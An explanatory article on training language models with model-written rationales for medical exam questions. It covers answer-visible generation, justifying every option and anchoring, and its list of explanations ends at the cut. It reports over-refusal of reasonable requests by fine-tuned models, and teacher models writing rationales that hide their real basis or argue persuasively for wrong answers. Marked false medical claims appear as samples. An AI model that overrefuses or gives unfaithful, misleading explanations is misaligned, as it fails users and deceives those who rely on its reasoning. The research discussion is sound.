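# Training on model-written rationales: why unfounded explanations can raise benchmark scores and hide errors

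## What is a model-written rationale, and how does it become training data?

A rationale is a written explanation in support of an answer, such as a sentence or two justifying a choice on an exam. Language models can write rationales at very little cost, and developers use those written by one model to train another. Medicine suits this practice because its licensing and entrance exams have produced many multiple-choice questions with answer keys. A key can be used to check a rationale's final answer but not the explanation leading up to it, which can be wrong even when the answer is correct.

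The training is usually fine-tuning, in which a model that already handles language in general is trained further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Each example pairs an input with a target, which is the text the model should produce. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the target more probable given the input. When another model wrote the targets, that model is called the teacher, and the model being trained, usually a smaller one, is called the student. Training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs is called distillation. Here, those outputs include the teacher's rationales as well as its answers.

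Take an invented exam question:

> A 34-year-old woman has felt tired for three months. Blood tests show anaemia, small red cells and low ferritin. What is the most likely cause? (A) Iron deficiency. (B) Thalassaemia trait. (C) Anaemia of chronic disease. (D) Sideroblastic anaemia.

The body stores iron in a protein called ferritin, so a low ferritin level means the iron stores have run down, and the correct answer is A. Thalassaemia trait is a mild inherited fault in making haemoglobin. Anaemia of chronic disease comes with long-lasting inflammation or infection, and sideroblastic anaemia occurs when the bone marrow fails to build iron into haemoglobin. None of these three conditions would empty the iron stores by itself.

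A developer can turn this question into two quite different training examples.

| | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Without a rationale | The question and its four options | A |
| With a rationale | The question and its four options | The patient has small red cells and a low ferritin, so her iron stores are depleted. Thalassaemia trait never causes small red cells, which rules it out. In anaemia of chronic disease, ferritin is usually normal or high. The answer is A. |

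Most of the longer target is sound, but the sentence about thalassaemia trait is false, because the trait typically does make red cells small. The evidence against the trait here is the ferritin, which the trait alone would leave normal. A junior doctor who learned the false rule would diagnose this patient correctly but could misdiagnose a later patient who has small cells and plenty of iron.

Training on questions and correct answers alone, as in the upper row, is label-only fine-tuning. With a rationale in the target, the arithmetic of training changes. Write x for the question, r for the rationale, y for the answer and π for the probability that the student assigns to a text. The standard objective, which *Generative Reward Models* (2024) sets out for data of this kind, is to make the rationale and the answer jointly probable, and that splits into two parts:

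$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(y, r \mid x)\right] = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(r \mid x) + \log \pi(y \mid x, r)\right]$$

Each part is a sum over tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. In the example above, the explanation has about forty words and the answer is a single letter, so nearly all the terms come from the explanation. The formula treats the thalassaemia sentence the same as the sentences around it, so training pushes the student just as strongly to reproduce it.

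### Two ways to get a rationale

The more cautious method, called answer filtering, hides the answer from the teacher. The teacher receives the question, writes a rationale and then chooses an option. The developer adds the rationale to the training set if that option matches the answer key and discards it otherwise. This method is attractive because it needs no expert or reference explanation. It assumes that rationales ending in correct answers are better on the whole than those ending in wrong ones.

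How much better depends on the task. In long addition, a mistake in one column nearly always makes the total wrong, so a correct total is good evidence that the working is correct. A correct multiple-choice answer is weaker evidence because it can easily be a guess. Suppose a teacher properly works out 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 40. About one in four of those guesses, or 10, will be right. The filter then passes 70 rationales, and one in seven of them explains a guess. The thalassaemia rationale would also pass, although its answer wasn't a guess. The ferritin result led to the right answer, and the false sentence didn't change it.

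The other method, answer-visible generation, puts the correct answer in the teacher's prompt and asks the teacher to explain it. Its great advantage is that it produces rationales even for questions the teacher cannot answer. A filter returns nothing for these questions, and they may be the ones on which a student most needs help. The drawback is that the teacher now has to produce text that leads to option A, rather than work out what is wrong with the patient. Some developers go further and have the teacher argue for each option in turn, including the wrong ones.

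People explain answers this way too. For *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to explain answers to CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, after showing them the correct option. A question-answering model given these explanations during both training and testing reached 89.8% accuracy, against 63.8% for the same kind of model without explanations. The researchers called the comparison unfair because the crowdworkers had seen the answers, and 58% of the explanations contained the correct answer. An explanation written towards a known answer tends to contain that answer, and it can help a model for that reason alone.

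### STaR puts the two together

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), combined the two methods in a loop. They began with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and ten worked examples of question, rationale and answer. GPT-J attempted each of the 9,741 training questions in CommonsenseQA, and the researchers kept the rationales that led to correct answers. For the questions it got wrong, they marked the right option "(CORRECT)" in the prompt and had it try again, which they called rationalization. They then removed the mark, so the training example read as though the model had reached the answer unaided. They fine-tuned the original GPT-J on both sets of rationales, used the improved model to write the next round, and repeated the loop until accuracy stopped rising.

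On held-out CommonsenseQA questions, GPT-J scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone, 68.8% with filtered rationales, and 72.5% once rationalization was added. GPT-3, which is about thirty times larger, scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. Rationalized examples covered only 8.5% of the training questions in the final round, but the share that the model could answer without a hint had also grown, from about 70% to 78%. The hints therefore seem to have helped partly by enabling the model to answer more questions without them. On grade-school maths problems, adding rationalization barely changed accuracy (10.1% to 10.7%).

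Zelikman and colleagues include in their appendix examples of rationales that got through with correct final answers but bad reasoning. One question asks where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run home. The model's rationale is that squirrels are not small dogs, so the answer is a tree. The premise is true but doesn't support the answer. Another question is about a man waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The rationale is that an airport is a place where people wait for flights, so the answer is the train station. This second rationale came from a version of the experiment in which some training examples still showed the hint, and the model had apparently learned to choose the hinted option regardless of the reasoning before it.

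They also tried sampling at a higher temperature instead of using hints, which makes each word choice more random and the attempts more varied. More attempts then reached the right answer by wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse than those trained with plain filtering. So a rationale can pass the filter without being good for the student.

### The exams, and a medical training set

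Two collections of exam questions dominate the medical work on this subject. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, which draws on medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Its English part has 12,723 four-option questions, 1,273 of them in the test set. Many describe a patient at some length and ask for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment or the mechanism behind a symptom, so the reader has to combine several findings. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) introduced a larger collection of the same name, with 193,155 shorter questions, averaging about thirteen words, from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and mock tests in 21 subjects. Unlike MedQA, it includes an explanation for each solution. A model's score on either collection is the proportion of questions it answers correctly.

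Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2024) included MedQA's English and mainland Chinese questions in MMedBench, a collection of 53,566 questions in six languages, which they presented in *Towards building multilingual language model for medicine*. To produce rationales for the questions, they used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as the teacher. They used the simplest form of answer-visible generation, giving GPT-4 the question, the options and the correct choice, and telling it to "analyze the reasons for choosing this particular option in 100 words".

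Three human annotators then checked the rationales for 200 questions per language, all drawn from the test portion. They passed 94.7% of them, leaving 1,136 for use in evaluation. Nobody reviewed the 45,048 rationales in the training portion in this way. To pass, a rationale had to agree with the established answer and set out the logic behind it instead of merely repeating it. Qiu and colleagues describe the aim of the check as ensuring correct content, and an annotator who noticed a glaring error might well have rejected the rationale, but neither criterion required every claim to be true. The thalassaemia rationale agrees with the answer key and gives an argument, so it would pass the criteria as worded.

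A second reason to be careful with the 94.7% is that GPT-4 scored 74.27%, averaged over the six languages, when it was asked the test questions without the answers or worked examples. If the checked sample was typical, around a fifth of it consisted of acceptable explanations for answers that GPT-4 would not have reached on its own in that setting. Those explanations may still be good, since a hint can help a model recall relevant facts. But the ability to write an acceptable rationale for an answer is weak evidence of the ability to find that answer.

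Training on the rationales raised the student models' scores. Llama 3, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, scored 58.72% on MMedBench after label-only fine-tuning and 62.79% after fine-tuning with the rationales included. Two versions of another open model, InternLM, gained a little over two points each. Qiu and colleagues judged the students' own explanations mainly by automatic measures of similarity to GPT-4's checked rationales. In a smaller exercise, medical postgraduates ranked the outputs of six models. Similarity is a poor test of truth, because a student that repeats a teacher's mistake word for word scores higher on these measures than one that corrects it.

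### Plausible, factual, faithful

A "good explanation" can mean at least three things, and a rationale may have any one of them without the others.

A rationale is plausible if it convinces a reader, factual if each claim in it is true, and faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness and criticizes researchers for conflating the two. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), likewise defines plausibility by how logical an explanation seems to its audience, whether or not it is correct. Factuality needs a separate check. In *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025), clinicians scored models' justifications for factuality, then marked the most incorrect claim in each justification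 that scored below 5.

The anaemia question gives a case of each.

- Plausible only: the teacher has the key in its prompt and produces the smooth paragraph about thalassaemia trait. Many readers would accept it. It contains a false claim, and the answer came from the key, which the paragraph never mentions.
- Factual only: with the key again in its prompt, the teacher writes "Red cells carry oxygen. Ferritin is a protein. The answer is iron deficiency." Every word is true, but the facts give nobody a reason to choose A, and they had no part in the choice.
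- Faithful only: a model picks A because A comes first, and writes "The first option is always correct, so the answer is A." The rule is false and no examiner would buy it, yet it is an accurate account of how the model got there.

When a teacher model writes an answer-visible rationale, its real basis for the answer is that the prompt contained it. A rationale stating this would be useless for teaching medicine, but one written as if its reasoning had led to the answer is close to unfaithful by design. It can still be entirely factual, and that may matter most for training a student.

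Readers can judge an explanation's plausibility, and experts with time and references can judge its factuality, but faithfulness is harder to judge. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure it, since anyone who already understood the model's workings would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any explanation is completely faithful, and would prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness. In practice, researchers change the input and check how the answer responds. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of three commercial models on medical tasks, includes a test that removes the elements an explanation relies on and checks whether the prediction changes. For example, if a model's explanation cites low ferritin as the reason for choosing iron deficiency, a researcher could delete the ferritin result and see whether the model still chooses iron deficiency.

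Such tests can miss clues that the model used. If the test deletes the small red cells instead, the low ferritin still points to A, so the answer may stay the same even if the model used both clues. This may partly explain why *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that correct answers often had lower causal faithfulness than incorrect ones, because easy questions tend to contain more clues than the model needs. Whatever the cause, a high exam score doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful.

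### Voting over many rationales

One more technique turns up constantly alongside rationales, and it works after training, when the model is answering questions. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model answer the same question many times, with some randomness, writing out its reasoning each time. They then took the most frequent final answer. If the model produces m rationales ending in answers a₁ to aₘ, self-consistency returns the option a with the largest count:

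$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The idea is that different sound lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones lead to a range of answers. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM model improved from 56.5% to 74.4% on grade-school maths problems. The gain was smaller on CommonsenseQA, from 79.0% to 80.7%, where each question has only four wrong options.

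The formula does not include the rationales. Suppose 29 of 40 samples on the anaemia question end in iron deficiency, and 15 of those 29 include the false claim about thalassaemia trait. The vote is still A, as it would be if all 29 rationales were free of errors. The size of the majority can also serve as a measure of the model's confidence. Calibration is how closely such confidence matches how often the model is right.

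Voting can also help select training data. Zelikman and colleagues suggested that when questions have no answer key, the majority answer could serve as one, and the filter would keep the rationales that agree with it. If most of the samples shared a mistake, that mistake would then enter the training set along with the explanations for it.

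## How does a model justify every option, and why do the wrong justifications sound right?

Every-option justification produces several rationales from one multiple-choice question. A program prompts the teacher once for each option, asking for an explanation that supports it, so a four-option question yields four rationales. This is a form of answer-visible generation, and here the visible answer is wrong in three of the four prompts. The developer doesn't need an answer key, and the teacher doesn't need to be able to pick the right option.

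The developer can then pass all four rationales to a second model, which picks an option. With an answer key, the developer can also use the set to train a model to write rationales like the one for the correct option and unlike the other three. A medical school could use the same set as an exercise, asking students to find the flaw in three of the four. Researchers also use explanations of each candidate answer to estimate a model's confidence.

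A student model or a medical student may learn from a bad argument that is labeled as bad. But if the developer drops the labels and trains on all four rationales as ordinary explanations, three quarters of the training text leads to wrong answers.

### Four arguments about one patient

The 34-year-old woman from the earlier example has anaemia, small red cells and low ferritin, and the correct answer is iron deficiency. The table gives an invented rationale for each option, with the false claims in bold.

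| Option | Rationale | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| A. Iron deficiency | Her low ferritin shows that her iron stores have run down. Without enough iron, the marrow makes small red cells. Heavy periods are a common cause at her age. | None, though the question doesn't mention her periods. |
| B. Thalassaemia trait | The trait makes red cells small and can cause mild anaemia. **The body uses up its iron replacing the faulty haemoglobin, so ferritin falls.** **The trait usually appears in a person's thirties**, which fits three months of tiredness. | The trait alone leaves ferritin normal. People inherit it and have it from birth. |
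| C. Anaemia of chronic disease | Long-lasting inflammation traps iron in the body's stores, where the marrow cannot use it. The red cells may then be small. **Because the iron is trapped, ferritin in the blood is low.** | Ferritin is usually normal or high. Nothing in the question points to inflammation either. |
| D. Sideroblastic anaemia | The marrow cannot build iron into haemoglobin. Some forms of the condition produce small red cells. **The unused iron leaves the body, so the stores empty and ferritin is low.** | The unused iron builds up, so ferritin is usually normal or high. |

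Five of the nine sentences supporting B, C and D are true. Each of the three rationales also contains a false claim about ferritin, because ferritin is the finding that separates the four options. Anaemia and small red cells are compatible with all of them. A rationale for B has to address the low ferritin, and a true statement about it would count against B.

It could also leave ferritin out, as in "Thalassaemia trait is a common inherited cause of small red cells and mild anaemia, so the answer is thalassaemia trait." The medical claim is true, so someone checking claim by claim would find nothing wrong until the conclusion.

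If the findings in a question rule out an option, any justification for that option must start from a false statement, ignore a finding or make an error in reasoning. In many exam questions, though, the findings don't rule out every wrong option, because the question asks for the *best* treatment and offers the second-best as another choice. A rationale for the second-best treatment might be true in every sentence and err only in how it weighs the facts.

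The false claims in the table are also easy to believe. The one about chronic disease cites a real mechanism, the trapping of iron, but misstates its effect on ferritin. A reader who remembers the mechanism but not its effect may well find the sentence helpful.

### What experts do with wrong options

Medical educators also write about every option, but they explain why the wrong ones are wrong. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents two sets of questions with these explanations. The first, JAMA Clinical Challenge, has 1,524 difficult real cases that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published between July 2013 and October 2023. The second, Medbullets, has 308 simulated questions in the style of the later stages of the US medical licensing exam. The experts' explanations average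 about 630 words in the first set and 410 in the second.

In one of the JAMA cases, the expert uses MRI results to explain why the patient didn't need any of the three wrong options, which were a positron emission tomography scan, a biopsy and radiotherapy. An expert writing about the anaemia question would use ferritin in much the same way: "Thalassaemia trait leaves ferritin normal, so B is wrong." A reader would learn from this the fact that the justification for B gets backwards.

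A model can explain why each option is right or wrong if the prompt gives it the correct answer and asks why that answer beats the others. Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025), in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, produced more than 500,000 medical rationales in English, Italian and Spanish that weigh the options before reaching a known answer. In one example, a young man has a heart murmur that gets louder when he strains against a closed airway. The model concludes that he has hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, and rules out the alternatives one by one. It rejects aortic insufficiency, for instance, because that murmur occurs in a different phase of the heartbeat.

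Training on such text raised exam scores. Ferrazzi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions and answers alone, and it averaged 51.6% over nine combinations of exam and language. Adding rationales raised the average to 54.3%, or to 56.7% when the teacher model had also been given relevant Wikipedia passages before writing. Because the comparison adds or removes whole rationales, it is unclear how much of the gain came from discussing the wrong options. The rationales also rejected those options, so the results are little evidence about training on arguments in their favour.

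### PINTO: a second model reads the arguments

*PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes a complete system built around justifying every answer option, for everyday-knowledge questions rather than medical ones. A large model writes the rationales, and a small one reads them and answers.

The justifications are written by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters that receives no further training. Its prompt opens with about seven solved examples. In one, the question is what people use to absorb extra ink from a fountain pen, the answer is blotter, and the reason is that blotting paper absorbs liquids well. The program then adds a new question with its options, names one option as the answer, and lets the model continue with a reason. It repeats this for every option without indicating which is correct. In the solved examples, however, the named answer is always right and always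 followed by a reason, so the model is continuing a pattern in which every named answer deserves support.

Wang and colleagues used one rationale per option because a rationale tends to reveal the answer it supports. With a single rationale per question, the writing model would in effect have chosen the answer before the second model read anything. Their design also assumes that a rationale will agree with accurate knowledge "if and only if" its option is correct. They reasoned that a model should have difficulty retrieving correct knowledge to support a wrong answer.

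The answering model is T5-base, with 220 million parameters. It receives the question x, all the options and one rationale rᵢ. The program then measures how probable the model finds the option aᵢ that the rationale supports. An option can be several tokens long, so the score is an average over its tokens t:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|a_i|}\sum_{j} \log P\left(t_i^{\,j} \mid t_i^{\,1},\ldots,t_i^{\,j-1},\, x,\, a_1,\ldots,a_n,\, r_i\right)$$

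Once each option has a score, a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the system picks the option with the highest:

$$P(a_i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct option. The trouble is that the answering model can do this without using the rationales at all, for example by learning which words in a question tend to go with which words in a correct option. Wang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for being confident when the rationales are no good. During training, the program damages the rationales in one of two ways, chosen at random. It either hides them from the model completely or replaces 30% of their tokens with random ones. The model must then match a softer target:

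$$T'(a_i) = (1-\varepsilon)\,T(a_i) + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

Here T is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, n is the number of options, and ε sets how much confidence to take away. With four options and an ε of 0.2, the target for the correct option falls from 1 to 0.85, and each wrong option gets 0.05. The full training objective adds the loss on intact rationales to the loss on damaged ones:

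$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(a^{*} \mid r_1,\ldots,r_n)\; -\; \sum_i T'(a_i)\,\log P(a_i \mid r'_1,\ldots,r'_n)$$

In this formula, a* is the correct option and r′ is a damaged rationale. The model can do well on both parts only if it is confident when the rationales are intact and less confident when they are damaged, so training encourages the model to use them.

The table shows the percentage of questions that the answering model got right, averaged over four training runs.

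| | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 58.68 | 58.12 | 55.85 | 35.58 |
| Rationales for every option, no penalty | 59.48 | 57.11 | 56.65 | 37.50 |
| PINTO (rationales and penalty) | 61.67 | 60.87 | 58.85 | 37.82 |

Supplying the rationales without the penalty raised scores slightly on three datasets and lowered them on StrategyQA. Adding the penalty gave the best score on all four. The three-point gain on CommonsenseQA looks reliable, since results varied by only about 0.3 points from run to run. On StrategyQA, the runs varied by more than 2.5 points, about as much as the gain.

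Some evidence supports the idea that PINTO did better because its rationales contained good information. They were better guides to the answering model's choices than the rationales from the version without the penalty. Wang and colleagues also gave the answering model rationales that GPT-NeoX had written for the same options but a different, randomly chosen question. PINTO lost 2.62 points on CommonsenseQA, while the version without the penalty lost 0.88, so PINTO relied more on the rationales it was given.

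But a loss of 2.62 points is small for a system that scores about 62% and was given rationales for the wrong question. This could be partly because a rationale for "refrigerator" may describe refrigerators usefully whatever the question. The size of the writing model also made little difference. PINTO scored 61.10% on CommonsenseQA with rationales from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and 61.32% with rationales from GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Perhaps the small answering model couldn't use the better explanations, or GPT-3 also wrote better arguments for the wrong options. In either case, the gain seems to depend only loosely on the writing model's knowledge.

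The same experiments included ordinary distillation from GPT-NeoX to T5-base. The student scored 51.97% on CommonsenseQA when it wrote the reasoning first and 55.77% when it wrote the answer first, both below the 58.68% it reached with no rationales. GPT-NeoX was a poor teacher for this purpose, scoring only 38.41% on the same questions.

Human judges compared 100 of GPT-NeoX's rationales with human-written ones and found them nearly as factual (0.91 against 0.94, where 1 is best) but less complete (0.65 against 0.82). Wang and colleagues give no separate ratings for rationales that support wrong options, which would have tested their assumption directly. In one of the two examples they print, the question asks where to put leftover cake. The rationale for "oven" is that people use ovens to bake cakes, which is true but irrelevant. PINTO chose the refrigerator, while the version without the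 penalty chose the oven.

The other question is whether every astronaut has survived their space journey. For "yes", GPT-NeoX generated a rationale about the deaths of the Challenger crew, which are a reason to answer "no". For "no", it generated the claim that the first astronaut to die was Yuri Gagarin, in a plane crash. That claim is false, because Gagarin died in 1968, a year after Vladimir Komarov was killed on the Soyuz 1 mission. Wang and colleagues, who chose this rationale as an example, missed the error and describe it as factually correct.

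### The wrong answer as a premise

A student who meets a new question has only the question to work from. Using the notation introduced earlier, with x for the question, y for the answer and r for the rationale, the student's reasoning is a sample from P(r | x). A teacher that can see the answer samples from P(r | x, y) instead. A basic rule of probability connects the two:

$$P(r \mid x, y) = P(r \mid x)\,\frac{P(y \mid x, r)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

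The first factor on the right, P(r | x), is the probability that the model would write this rationale without being given the answer. It favours text that resembles ordinary medical explanation. The fraction is how much the rationale raises the probability of y, the answer in the prompt, so it favours text that leads to y. Whether the rationale is true matters only indirectly, because models have usually read more true statements about a disease than false ones, and true statements usually lead to the right answer.

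When y is wrong, that second connection works in reverse. Suppose a teacher might write either of two sentences about thalassaemia trait. With no answer fixed, it writes the true one ("the trait leaves ferritin normal") 10% of the time and the false one ("the trait uses up the body's iron") 0.1% of the time, so the true sentence is a hundred times more likely. Suppose also that it then chooses option B 0.1% of the time after the true sentence and 90% of the time after the false one. With B fixed as the answer, the comparison becomes 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 for the true sentence against 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 for the false one, so the false sentence is now nine times more likely.

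The numbers are invented, and real models don't follow the rule exactly, because adding an answer to the prompt changes the text the model is responding to. But the example shows why wrong justifications sound right. The teacher can write a rationale for B without checking whether B is correct. The requirement to lead to B selects for false or incomplete claims, while the first factor still selects for the vocabulary, tone and structure of a good explanation.

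A model could object that the evidence doesn't support B. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this with medical requests. The researchers took 50 drugs, each with a brand name and a generic name, and asked five models for a persuasive letter telling people that the drug under one name had new side effects and that they should take it under the other name instead. The request makes no sense, since both names refer to the same drug. According to the researchers' earlier work, all five models could match such names almost perfectly.

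GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs. The smaller of two Llama 3 models wrote it for 47, and the larger one refused in 21 cases. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the results show that a model can have the relevant knowledge and not use it to question a request.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected how the models responded. When told they were free to refuse, GPT-4o refused 31 times and GPT-4 refused 32 times. When also asked to recall the relation between the two names first, both refused 47 times and gave the correct reason. With this combined prompt, the smaller Llama model refused without giving the right explanation in 33 cases, up from one.

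Fine-tuning also helped. After training on 300 examples of well-explained refusals, GPT-4o-mini rejected all of 100 similar requests about cancer drugs, up from 12 before, and gave the correct reason in 79. However, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and the fine-tuned Llama model with only 12. Chen and colleagues consider this balance acceptable because the models explained their refusals, but refusing a quarter or more of reasonable requests would annoy most users.

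A developer who asks for an argument in favour of thalassaemia trait wants the teacher to comply, and a refusal leaves a gap in the dataset. The prompt could still allow the teacher to reply that no sound argument exists. For a question like the anaemia one, that reply would be more informative than the paragraph it replaced.

### Telling the teacher to hide the answer

Developers know that a teacher may lean on the answer, and many try to prevent this through the prompt. The one that Ferrazzi and colleagues used for their medical rationales is a good example. It gives the teacher, a 32-billion-parameter model called Qwen3-32B, the question, the options, some background from Wikipedia and the correct answer. The instructions that follow amount to this:

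- Explore the question, and work in any useful line of thought "as if you discovered them yourself".
- Evaluate the options carefully and build a logical explanation.
- Do not mention the background text or the answer supplied.
- Do not assume that the supplied answer is correct. Decide from the reasoning alone, and if the conclusion disagrees with that answer, acknowledge the problem and refine the response.

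The last instruction calls for a real test of the answer, which most such prompts do not. But the instruction before it calls for concealment, and the researchers also discarded any rationale that ended in a different option from the key, so any rationale that maintained an objection to the key never reached the training set.

The researchers discarded fewer than 5% of the rationales. On separate English questions from MedMCQA, the source of most of the training questions, the teacher model chose the correct option about 69% of the time after seeing two solved examples, and about 75% when those examples included rationales. The Wikipedia background may account for some of the gap between 75% and 95%. The rest presumably comes from seeing the answer, which means that many rationales in the finished dataset read as if the teacher had worked out answers it would have missed without being shown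 them.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to determine quantitatively whether concealment changes how the teacher writes or only what it reveals. They call the influence of a visible answer "anchoring" and measure it in three ways.

Lexical anchoring is the overlap in wording between the rationale and the answer. It covers the content words w that appear in the answer but not in the question, and gives more weight to rare words:

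$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\sum_{w} \text{idf}(w)\,\min\left(\text{tf}_r(w),\, \text{tf}_y(w)\right)}{\sum_{w} \text{idf}(w)\,\text{tf}_y(w)}$$

Here tf counts how often a word occurs in the rationale or the answer, and idf gives rarer words more weight. A score of 0 means none of the answer's own words appear in the rationale, and 1 means they all do, as often as in the answer.

Trajectory anchoring looks at the writing process. At each point in a rationale, a model has a range of possible next tokens, and entropy (H) measures how uncertain it is among them. Peng and colleagues compare the model's uncertainty without the answer to its uncertainty with it, and average the difference over the rationale:

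$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t=1}^{|r|}\left[H\left(p(\cdot \mid x,\, r_{<t})\right) - H\left(p(\cdot \mid x,\, y,\, r_{<t})\right)\right]$$

If seeing the answer makes each next word of a rationale much easier to predict, the answer is influencing the rationale, even when none of the answer's words appear in it. To save computing time, the researchers estimated this effect from five points spread along each rationale.

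Probabilistic anchoring runs in the other direction and asks how far the rationale gives the answer away:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{prob}} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\ell(y \mid x, r) - \ell(y \mid x)}{-\,\ell(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The symbol ℓ stands for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. If a model gives a one-token answer a probability of 1/4 before reading the rationale and 1/2 afterwards, the score is 0.5. The numerator is the logarithm, averaged per token, of the ratio P(y | x, r)/P(y | x) from the earlier rule. It therefore measures the same increase in the answer's probability that favours a false sentence when the answer is wrong. But a high score isn't always a bad sign, since any good explanation makes its conclusion easier to guess.

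The questions in this study were real users' requests to chatbots, and the answers were long replies written by a strong model, quite unlike exam options. Peng and colleagues had a smaller model write the reasoning behind each reply under several prompts. A neutral prompt left the model free to mention the reply. A suppression prompt added an order, repeated three times, not to reveal or hint at the reply. A stronger version also threatened punishment "by the Almighty Ruler" for any leak. The table gives the results on a rescaled range, where 0 matches reasoning written without the answer and higher scores mean more dependence on the answer. The last row shows the researchers' own method.

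| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Suppression | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Stronger suppression | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the shared vocabulary but increased the answer's influence on the writing. Peng and colleagues compare this to people trying not to think of a white bear and ending up thinking of one. The model may have to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it.

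The increase is uncertain. With a second model, Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8 under suppression and to 50.4 under the stronger version. Two other suppression prompts, reported in an appendix, lowered it slightly on the original model. An earlier measure had also seemed to show an increase, but most of it disappeared when the researchers recalculated the measure, and they dropped it. The white-bear explanation is still a hypothesis, because the researchers left testing for it inside the model to future work. It is safer to conclude that telling a teacher to hide the answer does little to stop it from using the answer. Ratings of 500 of the rationales by two newer models support this conclusion. One model rated the suppressed rationales as marginally more answer-driven than the neutral ones, and the other rated them as slightly less so.

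### Writing an outline first

In Peng and colleagues' alternative, structural skeleton-guided reasoning, the teacher first writes an outline of about six to twelve short steps, each labelled from a fixed list of eight types, such as planning, retrieval, inference, evaluation or backtracking. Each step describes an operation without its result, so the teacher can write "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The teacher then writes the full rationale by following the outline. It can see the answer at both stages, but an outline without results passes on less of the answer.

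This reduced all three kinds of anchoring, as the table shows. The researchers also checked that the rationales hadn't just become vague. A judge found that 98.9% of them were still aimed at the same request and kind of reply as the original answer, compared with 99.6% under the neutral prompt.

They then fine-tuned students on 100,000 rationales of each type. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 after training on neutral rationales, 51.5 with suppression and 56.3 with outlines. It scored 59.5 when the rationales came from a teacher fine-tuned to write outlines. On MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model can keep to instructions over a long conversation, the student scored 38.2 with neutral rationales, but only 35.5 with suppression and 33.0 with the stronger version of suppression. It scored 41.2 with rationales from the fine-tuned teacher.

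A smaller comparison, with 16,000 training questions, included rationales from a teacher that had never seen the answer. Students trained on these scored 45.2 on ArenaHard, or 46.7 when the teacher kept the best of three attempts. Students trained on neutral rationales from a teacher that could see the answer scored 44.0, so showing the teacher a good answer did not improve the training material. Outlines raised the score to 48.2, or 55.1 with the specially trained teacher.

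Results were worse on unfamiliar material. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition before this training, 33.3% after training on neutral rationales, and 44.2% after training with the best outline method. Peng and colleagues think that answer-visible rationales taught the student a confident style that never explores alternatives, which fails when the answer isn't given. They also acknowledge that the training data contained little mathematics of this kind. There is no competition score for a student trained on reasoning written without the answer, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from showing the teacher the answer and how much from the choice of training questions.

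None of the three anchoring measures checks whether a statement is true, and the answers in these experiments were meant to be good ones. Justifying every option is a harder case because some of the options are wrong. An outline for the anaemia question might be to list the causes of small red cells, recall how each affects ferritin, compare that with the patient's result, and choose. A teacher that followed these steps correctly would choose iron deficiency. If the prompt requires it to justify thalassaemia trait instead, it must abandon the outline or misstate how a cause affects ferritin.

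## Why can training on unfounded rationales raise accuracy?

Label-only fine-tuning and fine-tuning with rationales use the same questions and the same answer key, so the extra text must account for any difference in score. It is odd that this text should help when nobody has checked it and some of it is false. Researchers have proposed at least five explanations, and more than one of them could be right:

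- **Leakage.** The rationale gives the answer away, and the model reads it off.
- **Extra training signal.** A student that has to predict the words of an explanation learns more about the question than one that has to predict a single letter.
- **Form.** The student picks up a way of working, such as checking a result, even when the particular steps are wrong.
- **Closeness.** Text written by a model resembles what the student would write anyway, which makes it easier to learn from.
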